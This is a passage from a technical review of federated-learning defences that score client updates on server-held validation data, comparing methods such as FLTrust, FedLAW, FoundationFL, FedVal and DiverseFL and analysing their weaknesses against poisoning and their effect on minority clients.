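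The FedGreed paper also describes the method as choosing the best of N averages, where N is the number of clients: the best model alone, the best two, the best three and so on up to all N. But the procedure it lists stops at the first model that doesn't help, so it can miss a longer list that might have done better. Testing every subset would avoid this problem, but there are 2^N − 1 of them, or 1,023 for only ten clients.

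The experiments used ten clients and the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Three, five or eight of the clients attacked from the tenth of 50 rounds onwards. They either trained on flipped labels or added Gaussian noise to their updates. The researchers also varied how unevenly they divided the classes among the clients. The table gives the percentage accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, averaged over three runs. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest.

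| Attack and data split | FedGreed, 3 / 5 / 8 attackers | Multi-Krum, 3 / 5 / 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, mildly uneven | 87.3 / 86.6 / 82.7 | 73.3 / 54.0 / 1.0 |
| Label flipping, very uneven | 77.8 / 72.4 / 52.3 | 59.8 / 43.8 / 11.5 |
| Gaussian noise, mildly uneven | 87.7 / 87.2 / 83.7 | 87.6 / 86.6 / 10.0 |
| Gaussian noise, very uneven | 19.4 / 11.7 / 11.3 | 79.8 / 71.9 / 10.0 |

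When no client attacked, FedGreed was about as accurate as plain averaging, so its stopping rule hardly reduced accuracy. Against label flipping, it was much more accurate than Multi-Krum, even though Multi-Krum was given the true number of attackers. But the comparison with eight attackers is not very informative, because with only ten clients Krum has no neighbours left to score each update against.

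FedGreed usually failed against Gaussian noise when data was split very unevenly across clients. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest client with only a few classes may make almost no progress on the server's broader data. Its update can then look like random noise, and an attacker's noise can score just as well. They call this vulnerability rare, but FedGreed's accuracy was below 20% in seven of the nine tests with this attack and split, across three datasets. The guarantee of matching a single honest client still holds in these cases, but it is of little use when no single client has a good model.

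The trusted dataset was also large. The server held the whole test set and used half of it for scoring, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. The average client had the same number for training, since ten clients shared 50,000 images. Fang and colleagues used 100 images for scoring. The comparison also omits a model trained on the server's images alone, which Xie and colleagues included as a check for Zeno++.

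### Learned weights instead of a yes or no

All these methods either keep an update or drop it. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let the server give each client a weight between the two extremes and adjust it during training. Their reasoning is that dropping clients can leave some classes underrepresented, which equal weights would not correct. The method, FedLAW, looks for weights w₁, …, wₙ and a model θ that minimise

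w₁f₁(θ) + … + wₙfₙ(θ)

where fᵢ is the loss on client i's own data. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. No weight may exceed a cap t, and at most s of the weights may be above zero.

Each training step needs two exchanges with the clients:

1. The clients send gradients for the current model. The server combines them using the old weights to get a trial model.
2. The clients send back their losses and gradients on the trial model.
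3. The server raises the weight of a client whose original gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients, and lowers it in proportion to the loss that the client reports.
4. It sets all but the s largest values to zero and adjusts the rest to satisfy the other limits.
5. It goes back to the original model and applies the first gradients with the new weights.

FedLAW thus judges a client partly by how its update works in combination with others. The server needs no clean data, but the clients report the losses and may lie about them. To reduce the damage, Parsa and colleagues propose rejecting suspiciously low losses and limiting the length of gradients, in addition to the cap on weights.

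Dropping a fixed number of clients is a special case. If s = n − b and t = 1/(n − b), the only permitted weights drop b clients and treat the rest equally. Parsa and colleagues stayed close to this case in their experiments. With 200 clients and 80 attackers, they set s to 120 and t to 1/110, so at least 110 clients had to have some weight and none could have more than about 9% above an equal share of 1/120. The server stopped adjusting the weights after 20 rounds, so an attacker who behaved well until then would keep its weight unless the server resumed the adjustments, which Parsa and colleagues suggest for attacks that start late.

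FedLAW did well against several attacks. On CIFAR-10 with moderately heterogeneous data and 40% of clients flipping labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best of the other defences. (Bulyan combines Krum with a kind of trimmed mean.) When 40% of clients reversed their gradients on very heterogeneous data, the figures were 59.4% and 56.2%.

FedLAW chose clients less accurately than this suggests. On very heterogeneous MNIST data with 20 of 200 clients reversing their gradients, it removed about 17 of the attackers and about seven honest clients. It did worse than plain averaging when 40% of clients used the "Little Is Enough" attack, in which attackers shift their updates only slightly from the average. Its accuracy on very heterogeneous MNIST data was then 70.1%, compared with 84.2% for plain averaging. Plain averaging was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.

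### Guessing the number of attackers wrong

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server scores all their updates below the honest ones. If it drops the ten lowest-scoring updates, ten malicious updates remain and make up 11% of the aggregate. If it drops 40, it removes every malicious update but also a quarter of the honest ones.

Guessing too low is usually the worse mistake, because a single attacker can control a plain average. A second defence after the test, such as the trimmed mean, reduces this risk but also needs a good guess. Fang and colleagues varied the number of extreme values that the trimmed mean drops at each end, from the true number of attackers upwards. Dropping more made their attack less effective but slightly raised the error when there was no attack. They point out that this higher error gives the server a reason to drop fewer.

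Removing too many updates did little harm in the tests of ERR and LFR. With no attack, each method removed 20 honest updates per round, and the union of the two removed up to 40, but the error rate did not change to two decimal places. However, these tests used logistic regression on handwritten digits, and many clients held similar data. If only a few clients have examples of some class, removing their updates could do far more harm.

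A server that samples its clients can drop the wrong number of updates in a round even if it knows exactly how many attackers there are in total. If it draws ten of the 100 clients each round, it will draw two of the 20 attackers on average, but three or more in about 32% of rounds. Even with perfect scores, it would have to drop five of the ten updates every round to remove all the sampled attackers in 99% of rounds.

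FedLAW's weights only partly correct a wrong guess of the number of attackers. Suppose 80 of 200 clients are attackers but the server is configured for 40, with s set to 160 and t to 1/150, following the method used in the experiments. The 120 honest clients can then have at most 120/150, or 80%, of the total weight. The other 20% has to go to attackers, however clearly they are identified. Removing the 40 worst clients and averaging the rest would leave the attackers with 25%. When there is no estimate of the number of attackers, Parsa and colleagues recommend starting with s equal to the number of clients and lowering it gradually, or choosing it by cross-validation. In their experiments, they set s from the true share of attackers.

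## Where a server can get clean validation data

Most of the defences so far assume that the server has trusted examples. In the experiments, researchers usually took these from the same benchmark as the clients' training data, which a real server cannot do. It has to find examples that meet four separate requirements:

- They are free of poison, in both the inputs and the labels.
- They represent what the clients train on.
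- There are enough of them to rank the updates.
- Attackers do not know them.

The server needs more validation examples when the updates it compares are closer in quality. Suppose it compares two updates by their average loss on n examples, and the gap between the two losses varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.1/√n. If the true gap is 0.02, the server needs 100 examples for that gap to be two standard errors from zero. If the true gap is 0.002, it needs 10,000. A validation set that is large enough early in training, when updates differ a lot, may be too small later.

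### Five possible sources

The server's operator can collect examples by hand. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) recommends this and gives the example of Google, which had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce data for next-word prediction. For digit recognition, the operator could pay people to label some digits. Manual collection is affordable for about 100 examples, and the operator controls the whole process, although a malicious insider could still poison the set. Making the examples representative is harder. A company's employees probably don't write like its users around the world, and the operator cannot look at the users' text to check.

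A trusted third party, such as a data vendor or a labelling firm, can supply more examples than the operator could collect. But the operator has to trust the supplier to check the examples properly and keep them confidential. The supplier also has no more information than the server about the clients' private data.

Clients that the server trusts could donate some of their data. This data is real, and it represents at least the clients that gave it. But if all the donors are large city hospitals, the server may give lower scores to updates from rural hospitals. Donors must also share raw data, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Even an honest donor may unknowingly donate poisoned data.

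Public datasets are large and cheap, but attackers can download them too. If a task has one standard benchmark, an attacker can guess that the server validates on it and tune an update to score well on it. Data from the open internet may also be poisoned, because anyone can publish there.

Finally, the server can generate synthetic examples. It can make as many as it needs and replace them every round, so the validation set can be large and is easier to keep secret. But if the generator's training data was poisoned or lacked examples of the clients' tasks, the synthetic examples may have the same faults. The generator may also mislabel examples.

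### FLTrust

Cao and colleagues built FLTrust around a small hand-collected set, which they call the root dataset. The server trains on it just as a client would, and trusts each client according to how closely the client's update points in the same direction as its own. One round goes as follows:

1. The server sends out the current model. Each client i trains it on local data and returns gᵢ, the new weights minus the old ones.
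2. The server trains the same model on the root dataset, which gives its own update, g₀.
3. For each client, the server computes the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
4. The client's trust score, TSᵢ, is this cosine if it is positive and zero otherwise.
5. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
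6. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the model by a multiple of the result.

In symbols, the aggregate is

g = Σ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Zeno++ also rescales updates and uses only their direction, but it either accepts or rejects each one. FLTrust can give an update partial weight, so the server doesn't need a threshold or an estimate of the number of attackers.

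Suppose a model has two weights, the server's own update is (1, 1), and four clients respond:

| Update | Client | Cosine | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | honest | 0.95 | (1.26, 0.63) | 3/7 |
| (1, 2) | honest | 0.95 | (0.63, 1.26) | 3/7 |
| (40, −20) | Byzantine | 0.32 | (1.26, −0.63) | 1/7 |
| (−50, −50) | Byzantine | −1 | none | 0 |

The aggregate is (0.99, 0.72), whereas a plain average would be (−1.75, −16.75). The update (40, −20) no longer has more influence because of its size, but it keeps a seventh of the weight because it points slightly towards the server's direction. An attacker who knows that direction can deliberately submit an update that points towards it.

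Cao and colleagues proved that FLTrust's model ends up within a bounded distance of the best model, however many clients are malicious. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. It also requires the root dataset and every client's data to come from one distribution, which excludes heterogeneous clients. The bound depends on a term that grows roughly like √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of weights in the model and |D₀| is the number of root examples. To keep this term constant while a model grows from a million weights to 100 billion, the server would need about 100,000 times as many root examples. That figure comes from the bound, and a real server might need far fewer.

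### Tests with 100 root examples

The experiments used five image datasets and one dataset of smartphone sensor readings. Most experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Cao and colleagues built the root dataset by drawing 100 examples at random from the clients' clean training data and removing them from the clients' share, so it was clean and representative.

With no attack, FLTrust was about as accurate as plain averaging. Under attacks meant to raise the error rate, its error rate was at most 0.04 higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an error rate of 0.16 without an attack, and FLTrust had at most 0.20 under these attacks. The trimmed mean's error rate reached 0.72 under the attack built for it. A backdoor attack on FLTrust had a success rate of at most 0.03.

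In one of the attacks, designed for FLTrust, the attacker knew every honest update and the server's own update, and searched for the poisoned updates that would push the aggregate as far as possible in the wrong direction. FLTrust stayed close to its normal accuracy with at least 40% of clients malicious on most of the datasets, and up to 60% on some. FLTrust therefore did not need secret root data to withstand this attack, although Cao and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

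The model still learned mostly from the clients' updates. On a heterogeneous version of MNIST, a model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust. When Cao and colleagues included the server's update in the average with a trust score of 1, the error rose to 0.07 without an attack and to 0.94 under the attack designed for FLTrust.

### How large and how balanced the root dataset has to be

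Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on the heterogeneous MNIST data. They found that 100 examples were enough and that using more reduced the error only slightly.

Bias mattered much more. The researchers drew a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. With ten classes, a share of 10% is balanced. The table gives error rates, and "attack" refers to the attack designed for FLTrust.

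| Share from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, attack | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
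| CIFAR-10, attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An error rate of 0.90 is no better than guessing among ten classes. FLTrust tolerated fairly well a root dataset with 40% of its examples from one class, which leaves fewer than seven examples for each of the other classes. At 60%, it still worked without an attack but failed on two of these three datasets under attack, so an operator who tested such a root dataset only without an attack would see little wrong with it. At 80% on CIFAR-10, the defence ruined the model even without an attacker, while plain averaging would have had an error rate of 0.16.

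These tests changed only the mix of classes. The images still came from the clients' pool, so the results don't show what happens when the root examples come from a different camera or population. In *Justinian's GAAvernor*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a learned agent on the server to combine the clients' gradients, and its validation data can come from a distribution that is similar to the clients' but not identical. The operator still has to judge what counts as similar without seeing the clients' data. They designed the method for cases in which half or more of the clients are malicious. The agent also leaves a readable record of how each client behaved, which can help the operator find the Byzantine ones.

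### 110,407 examples or 2,250

A more recent paper, *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026), compares two validation sets directly. Its clients learn to recognise 14 kinds of cyberattack, plus normal activity, in the network traffic of connected devices. Ten of the 100 clients train in each round. The server scores each of them by how much its model lowers the validation loss, averages each client's last five scores, and picks clients with higher averages more often in later rounds. The server never rejects an update, and none of the clients is malicious.

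The main validation set had 110,407 examples and was stratified, so each class had the same share as in the full data. The alternative had 2,250 examples, 150 from each of the 15 classes. Lakas and Ferrag used each set with three random seeds and tested the final models on the same data.

| Measure | 110,407 stratified | 2,250 balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.9% | 81.6% |
| F1, averaged over classes | 64.2% | 63.7% |
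| Precision | 80.3% | 73.9% |
| Test loss | 0.494 | 0.489 |

Precision is the share of a model's positive identifications that are correct, and F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found. Precision fell by 6.35 percentage points in Lakas and Ferrag's figures, although they write that every measure moved by less than one point. Precision also varied by four or five points between seeds, so three runs are too few to tell whether the fall is real.

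They argue that the differences are small because the score subtracts two losses on the same examples, so any bias in the set largely cancels out. But a bias cancels out only if it adds the same amount to both losses. Suppose a client's update lowers the loss by 0.2 on class A and raises it by 0.1 on class B. If 80% of the validation examples are from class A, the average loss falls by 0.14. If only 20% are, it rises by 0.04. The class mix can therefore change the sign of a score, and the FLTrust results show how much harm a badly skewed mix can do.

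The experiment suggests that a few thousand balanced examples can replace a much larger set when the server is choosing among honest clients. It offers little evidence about poisoning or language models, because the network had only 16,463 weights and both validation sets came from the same collection of traffic as the clients' data.

### A few poisoned examples in the trusted set

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how five other defences that rely on trusted examples perform when those examples are contaminated. These defences look for poison in a dataset, detect or remove backdoors in a trained model, or limit the effect of wrong labels during training. None of them is a federated defence.

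| Defence | Purpose | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | finds 99.95% | finds 3.11% |
| MNTD | detect models with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | score 99.9 | score 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | attack works 18.8% of the time | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | attack works 12.6% of the time | 81.8% |
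| MW-Net | train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | accuracy 91.2% | 81.8% |

(MNTD's score is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect detection.)

A test of model updates might not be this fragile, since it averages over all its examples. But one bad example can still change which update is selected when the scores are close. Suppose a validation set has 99 clean examples and one that carries a backdoor trigger and the attacker's label. Late in training, an honest update lowers the loss by 0.01 on each clean example and leaves it unchanged on the bad one. A backdoored update leaves the loss unchanged on the clean examples but lowers it from 5 to 1 on the bad one. The average loss falls by 0.0099 with the honest update and by 0.04 with the backdoored one, so the server selects the backdoored update.

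Manual inspection does not reliably remove poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three professional labelling firms and made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each set with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack. Three people inspected each set. They missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, and about 11% when the attacker had changed both labels and images. They missed more than 86%, which is close to chance, when the attacker had altered the images slightly and left the labels unchanged. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

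Those error rates leave a good deal of poison in the approved set. Given 900 clean and 100 poisoned images, inspectors who miss 11% of the poison and reject 9% of the clean images would approve about 11 poisoned images and 818 clean ones, making the approved set 1.3% poisoned. That is more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. If they miss 86% of the poison, the approved set is still about 9.5% poisoned. The study used only one dataset, of very small images, and people might do better with larger images.

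Automated methods were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues tested five that rank images by how unusual they look, and used each to pick the 100 most normal images per class. Their success varied widely with the attack, and several did worse than picking at random. Against Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves the labels correct, one method picked only poisoned images for the class under attack, although 90% of the images in that class were clean.

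Meta-Sift looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. A model trained only on clean examples should have a high loss on poisoned ones, because poisoning makes them different. Trying every split would be impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It repeats this with several models and random alterations of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the highest-weighted examples of each class. On CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of the 12 attacks tested.

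Meta-Sift could help an operator who starts from public or purchased data, but it assumes that most of the data is clean, and its precision drops when the operator asks for more examples. From about 39,000 traffic-sign images, it could select about 2,000 with high precision under the Narcissus attack. It also needs all the data in one place, so a federated server cannot use it on data that stays with the clients. The selected examples may also be clean but unrepresentative, since those with the highest weights may be the most typical.

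### The privacy objection and FoundationFL

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) object to the server holding any validation data. They argue that the server can hardly know how the clients' data is distributed, and that holding such data may violate the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

The privacy objection is stronger for records donated by clients than for text typed by a company's own employees, which reveals nothing about its users. But limiting what the server may learn about clients' data also makes it harder for the server to check that its own examples are representative.

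Their alternative, FoundationFL, uses no validation data. Despite its name, it is not about foundation models; the name refers to the median and the trimmed mean, which they call foundational aggregation rules. The server adds copies of one client's update to the pool before applying such a rule:

1. For each weight in the model, it notes the largest and smallest value that any client sent. This gives two extreme updates.
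2. It measures each client's distance to the nearer of the two extremes.
3. It picks the client for which this distance is greatest and copies that client's update, by default half as many times as there are clients.
4. It takes the median or trimmed mean of the clients' updates and the copies together.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues call the copies synthetic updates, but the server doesn't generate any new data. The copies make the pool more uniform, so malicious updates are harder to hide among varied honest ones. On MNIST with 20 of 100 clients malicious, the trimmed mean alone had an error rate of 0.27 under the attack designed against it. Adding the copies reduced the error to 0.05, the same as plain averaging without an attack. With 45 malicious clients, the error stayed at or below 0.12 under the attacks tested.

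The number of malicious clients the median can withstand depends on whose update the server copies. With 100 clients and 50 copies, there are 150 values for each weight. If the copied update is honest, the median can withstand up to 74 malicious clients. If it is poisoned, the 50 copies add to the malicious values, and the median can withstand at most 24. Two attackers can get a poisoned update copied in a model with one weight. Suppose three honest clients send +0.10, +0.11 and +0.12, and the attackers send −0.90 and −0.40. The update furthest from both extremes is −0.40, so the server copies it. Adding two copies moves the median from +0.10 to −0.40.

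The server sometimes chooses badly. When Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues applied the chosen update on its own, without the median or trimmed mean, the error rate under the attack built for Krum rose to 0.91. They therefore require most clients to be honest, a condition that clean validation data was supposed to remove. Their convergence proof also assumes that the server computes the synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data, although FoundationFL doesn't use such a dataset in practice.

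## When honest updates score poorly

A validation score measures how much an update improves the model on the server's own examples. A client whose work is rare among those examples can send an honest update and still score badly, sometimes worse than an attacker. Ren and colleagues raised this problem for foundation models.

### An honest update that loses to a harmful one

Suppose a model has two weights and its clients work on two tasks, A and B. At the current model, the gradient of the loss is a = (1, 0) on task A and b = (−0.3, 0.95) on task B. Honest clients send the gradient for their own task. The tasks conflict slightly, so a step that helps one does some harm to the other. An attacker sends p = (1, −0.5). The server uses the first-order score from Zeno++ without its size penalty, so each score is proportional to the inner product of the update and the validation gradient.

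The table shows how far each update lowers the loss, per unit of learning rate. A negative number means that the loss rises.

| Update | Task A | Task B | Score, 90% A and 10% B | Score, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (honest) | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| b (honest) | −0.30 | 0.99 | −0.17 | 0.35 |
| p (harmful) | 1.00 | −0.78 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The harmful update lowers the loss on task A as much as an honest one does, but it raises the loss on B by 0.78. This damage hardly affects the score when only 10% of the validation examples come from B. If the server keeps the best two of the three updates, it drops b, the honest B client's update, and averages a with p, which raises the loss on B by 0.54. When the validation examples are split equally between A and B, the server keeps a and b, and the loss falls by 0.35 on each task.

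Update b outscores p only if at least 42% of the validation examples come from B. A server that accepts every update with a positive score needs only 23% from B to accept b, but it would then accept p as well. A leave-one-out test would give the same wrong ranking as the first-order score when the server averages the updates and takes small steps.

Even a perfectly balanced validation set may not be enough when there are many tasks. Suppose there are 50 unrelated tasks, whose gradients all have length 1 and are at right angles. An honest client with data for one task scores 1/50, or 0.02. An attacker scores 0.136 by sending an update of the same length that helps slightly with each of 49 tasks and harms the fiftieth by the same amount. An honest client with data for all 50 tasks scores 0.141. The test therefore favours generalists over specialists, even if only the specialists can teach the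 model their task well.

### Zeno's guarantee for clients with different data

Xie and colleagues prove a separate result for Zeno when clients have different data. It still assumes that the validation loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, which is now the average of all the clients' losses, so the server has to validate on the whole distribution. Their example is volunteer computing, where a coordinator holds the full dataset and gives each volunteer a separate part, but a federated server has no such dataset.

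The result again limits the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over the rounds. Part of the bound shrinks as training continues, but the following part does not:

4V/m + 4bG/m + 2b²(m − q)G / (m²(m − b))

As before, m is the number of clients, q the number of Byzantine ones, b the number of updates the server drops and V the limit on the variance of honest gradients. G is a limit on the expected squared length of an honest gradient.

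The middle term, of order b/m, reflects the honest gradients missing from the average. If all clients draw data from the same distribution, the remaining gradients can replace the missing ones, and the only effect is more noise. If the clients' data differ, the missing gradients may contain information that no other client has. More training does not remove this error. Neither do larger batches, because G covers the whole gradient as well as its noise.

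The constants make this a weak guarantee. The squared length of the true gradient can never exceed G, so a bound of G or more adds no information. The middle term alone reaches G once the server drops a quarter of the updates. With 20 clients, that term is 0.2G if the server drops one update and 1.6G if it drops eight.

Xie and colleagues also repeated their label-flipping test, with 8 or 12 of 20 clients faulty, on disjoint parts of CIFAR-10. The bound therefore does not cover either setting. The server still drew its validation examples from the whole dataset. Zeno made reasonable progress, while the other rules did much worse, especially Krum. The researchers note that the differences in data made faulty gradients harder to tell from honest ones.

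The experiment's only reported results are curves of overall accuracy and training loss, which do not show whether Zeno kept dropping the same honest clients. The small validation samples may have helped prevent this. A random sample of four images includes any given class in only about 34% of rounds, so an honest client with data from one or two classes might score badly in one round and well in the next.

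### Rejection round after round

If the server drops a client's update once, the client can contribute again in the next round. Dropping the same clients every round does much more harm, because the model never learns what only their data covers, such as a rare class, language or task, and its loss on that material stays high.

The overall validation loss may barely reveal the problem. Suppose the loss starts at 2 on both tasks, and training lowers it to 0.5 on task A but leaves it at 2 on task B. If 10% of the validation examples come from B, the server measures an overall loss of 0.65, compared with 0.5 if the model had learned both tasks equally well.

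The test can partly correct itself. As the model learns task A, the gradient on A shrinks, so B makes up a larger share of the validation gradient. In the two-task example, if the gradient on B stays the same, b's score turns positive once the gradient on A has fallen to about 37% of its original length, and overtakes p's score at about 15%. But this may happen late in training, when little time is left to learn B. It also requires validation examples from B, without which b's score never rises above zero.

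Besides losing influence on the model, rejected clients can suffer damage to their reputation, be excluded from later tasks and miss payments (*Fairness in Federated Learning*, 2025), all of which may discourage them from taking part. Servers that use past scores to choose who trains next, as Lakas and Ferrag's method does, would add to the problem.

### How much the model and its minorities lose

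Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, distinguishes the effect of losing a client's data from the damage done by an attack. The study used medical datasets divided among four to six real hospitals, centres or regions. For each attack by a hospital, Malkani ran a control in which the same hospital was absent.

In the skin-lesion image test, the largest centre held 53% of the training data. Under robust rules that counted every centre equally, losing that centre's honest data reduced balanced accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and the attack itself reduced it by another 2.3 to 3.8 points. In the heart-disease test, the largest hospital held 41% of the data. Losing that data lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, while the attack changed it by at most 2.6 points. These rules compare updates with one another and use no validation data, but the figures suggest that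 a server that wrongly excludes a large honest client can do more damage than an attack that gets past a robust rule.

Malkani found that the median and similar rules gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. On the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the training data. On the other two datasets, larger institutions had the least influence.

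Comparison rules can fail in this way without any attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) tested Krum, the median and a version of the geometric median, which minimises the total distance to all the updates. All three matched ordinary training when clients had similar data, but stayed below 90% accuracy when the data differed. The paper illustrates the cause with an example in which nearly equal numbers of clients hold +1 and −1, so the true mean is close to zero, but each rule returns +1 or −1. The paper concludes that a rule has to select honest clients about equally often, which selection by validation score does not ensure.

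Defences against backdoors have similar side effects. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) found that Krum and Multi-Krum tend to reject unfamiliar information from honest clients as well as from the attacker. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021), a defence called RLR greatly reduced the success of a backdoor but seemed to make the model less fair, and this effect seemed to grow as the clients' data differed more.

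Overall accuracy can hide such harm, so *BOBA* (2022) also reports the largest drop in recall (the share of a class's examples that the model identifies) for any class. Multi-Krum usually had good overall accuracy in these tests but still lost noticeable recall on some classes. Giving the older aggregation rules extra data at the server did not improve them.

*FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence about validation-based selection. In one of its CIFAR-10 tests, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Plain averaging and most other methods had near-zero final accuracy on those two classes. LFR, which removes the updates with the worst effect on validation loss, did somewhat better. Valadi and colleagues think that LFR favoured the clients with all ten classes, but that those clients' updates also needed extra weight.

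LFR did less well on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each of 3,597 writers acts as a client. Even without an attack, it reached a lower final accuracy than FedVal, the researchers' own method. LFR dropped 40% of the updates in every round, and its validation set had the same uneven mix of characters as the training data. A validation-based test can therefore help or harm minority clients, depending on the validation examples and how many updates it drops.

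### FedVal: scoring by class or group

FedVal scores each update separately on every class and gives more importance to the classes on which the clients' models do worst. The score is

S = Σₖ [max(1, (L̄ₖ/L̄)^s₂) · s₁(L̄ₖ − Lₖ)/Dₖ + Cs₁]

where

- Lₖ is the loss of this client's model on validation examples of class k.
- L̄ₖ is the average of all the clients' losses on that class, and L̄ is the average over the whole validation set.
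- Dₖ is the mean absolute deviation of the clients' losses on class k. Dividing by it puts the classes on a common scale.
- s₁ controls how strongly differences between clients affect the score.
- s₂ controls how much extra importance a badly learned class receives. The server tries several values each round and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss on a balanced validation set.
- C, which is 3 in the experiments, gives an average client a positive score so that the server doesn't discard it.

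The server then averages the updates, weighting each by its score. It doesn't have to fix the number of updates to drop or estimate the number of attackers.

Suppose two A clients, one B client and one attacker take part in a round. The clients' average loss is 0.5 on task A and 1.5 on task B, so with a balanced validation set the overall average is 1. Setting s₂ = 3 multiplies the weight of results on B by 1.5³, or about 3.4. The table uses s₁ = 1 and gives each client's advantage over the average in units of Dₖ.

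| Client | Advantage on A | Advantage on B | Score without extra weight for B | FedVal score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each A client | 0.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 28% |
| B client | −2 | 2 | 6.00 | 10.75 | 45% |
| Attacker | 0.67 | −2 | 4.67 | −0.08 | 0% |

The extra weight for B reduces the attacker's share of the total from 19% to zero and raises the B client's share from 25% to 45%.

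The method helped underrepresented classes and groups. On FEMNIST, each digit has about four times as many examples as each letter, and lowercase letters are the rarest characters. FedVal raised accuracy on lowercase letters from 32% with plain averaging to 53%, while accuracy on the more common characters stayed similar. In a test on US Census Bureau income data, Valadi and colleagues added the recall of each demographic group to the score. Recall for underrepresented groups rose from 19% to 50%. The server had to know which groups to measure and have labelled examples of each.

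FedVal also continued to learn when 80% of clients attacked. One validation example per class was enough against an untargeted attack, and about 7.5 per class were enough against a backdoor. The researchers recommend ten.

An attacker cannot get a higher score from FedVal just by claiming to have unusual data, because the server measures the loss on each class. But it can get the extra weight intended for honest minorities by training on a class the model has learned badly. In the example, a B client controls 45% of the aggregate. If a malicious B client improves the model on B and also adds a backdoor that the validation examples don't trigger, the backdoor receives the same weight. The backdoor in the FedVal experiments is easier for a class-by-class test to detect, because it relabelled horses as deer, which raises the loss on ordinary pictures of horses.

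Colluding attackers could also distort the averages. Suppose one of ten clients sends a model with an enormous loss on some class. The other nine then all score about 0.56 deviations better than average on that class, however much they differ from one another. The server gives the first attacker no weight, but it can no longer tell a second attacker from the honest clients on that class. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it mostly irrelevant to classification because they say the loss there has an inherent limit. The usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so the server would have to impose one.

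### DiverseFL: a separate reference for each client

FedVal still judges all clients on one validation set. Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, propose DiverseFL, which compares each client's update with a reference computed from that client's own data:

1. Before training, each client sends a small sample of its data, with the same proportions of classes as the full set, to a secure enclave on the server. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the server's operator cannot read.
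2. In each round, the enclave trains the current model on each participating client's sample. This gives a guiding update for that client.
3. The enclave compares the client's update with its guiding update. The two must have a positive inner product, and the client's update must be between half and twice as long as the guiding one.
4. The enclave averages the updates that pass both tests.

In the two-task example, the guiding update for an honest B client would be close to b, so the client passes no matter how rare task B is. The method doesn't need a majority of honest clients or a single validation set that represents every client.

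Prakash and colleagues tested DiverseFL on 23 clients with data sorted by class, so each client had only a few classes. On MNIST, with five clients flipping labels, honest updates always pointed in roughly the same direction as their guiding updates. Updates from the three faulty clients shown in detail did so in at most three of 1,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10, with five clients sending random noise, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy using samples of 3% of each client's data, compared with 81.0% for a server that was told which clients were faulty. It outperformed FLTrust, which compares every client's update with the same reference update.

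With 17 of the 23 clients faulty, both DiverseFL and the fully informed server reached only 28.5%. Some classes appeared only in the faulty clients' data, so identifying those clients correctly could not make up for the missing classes.

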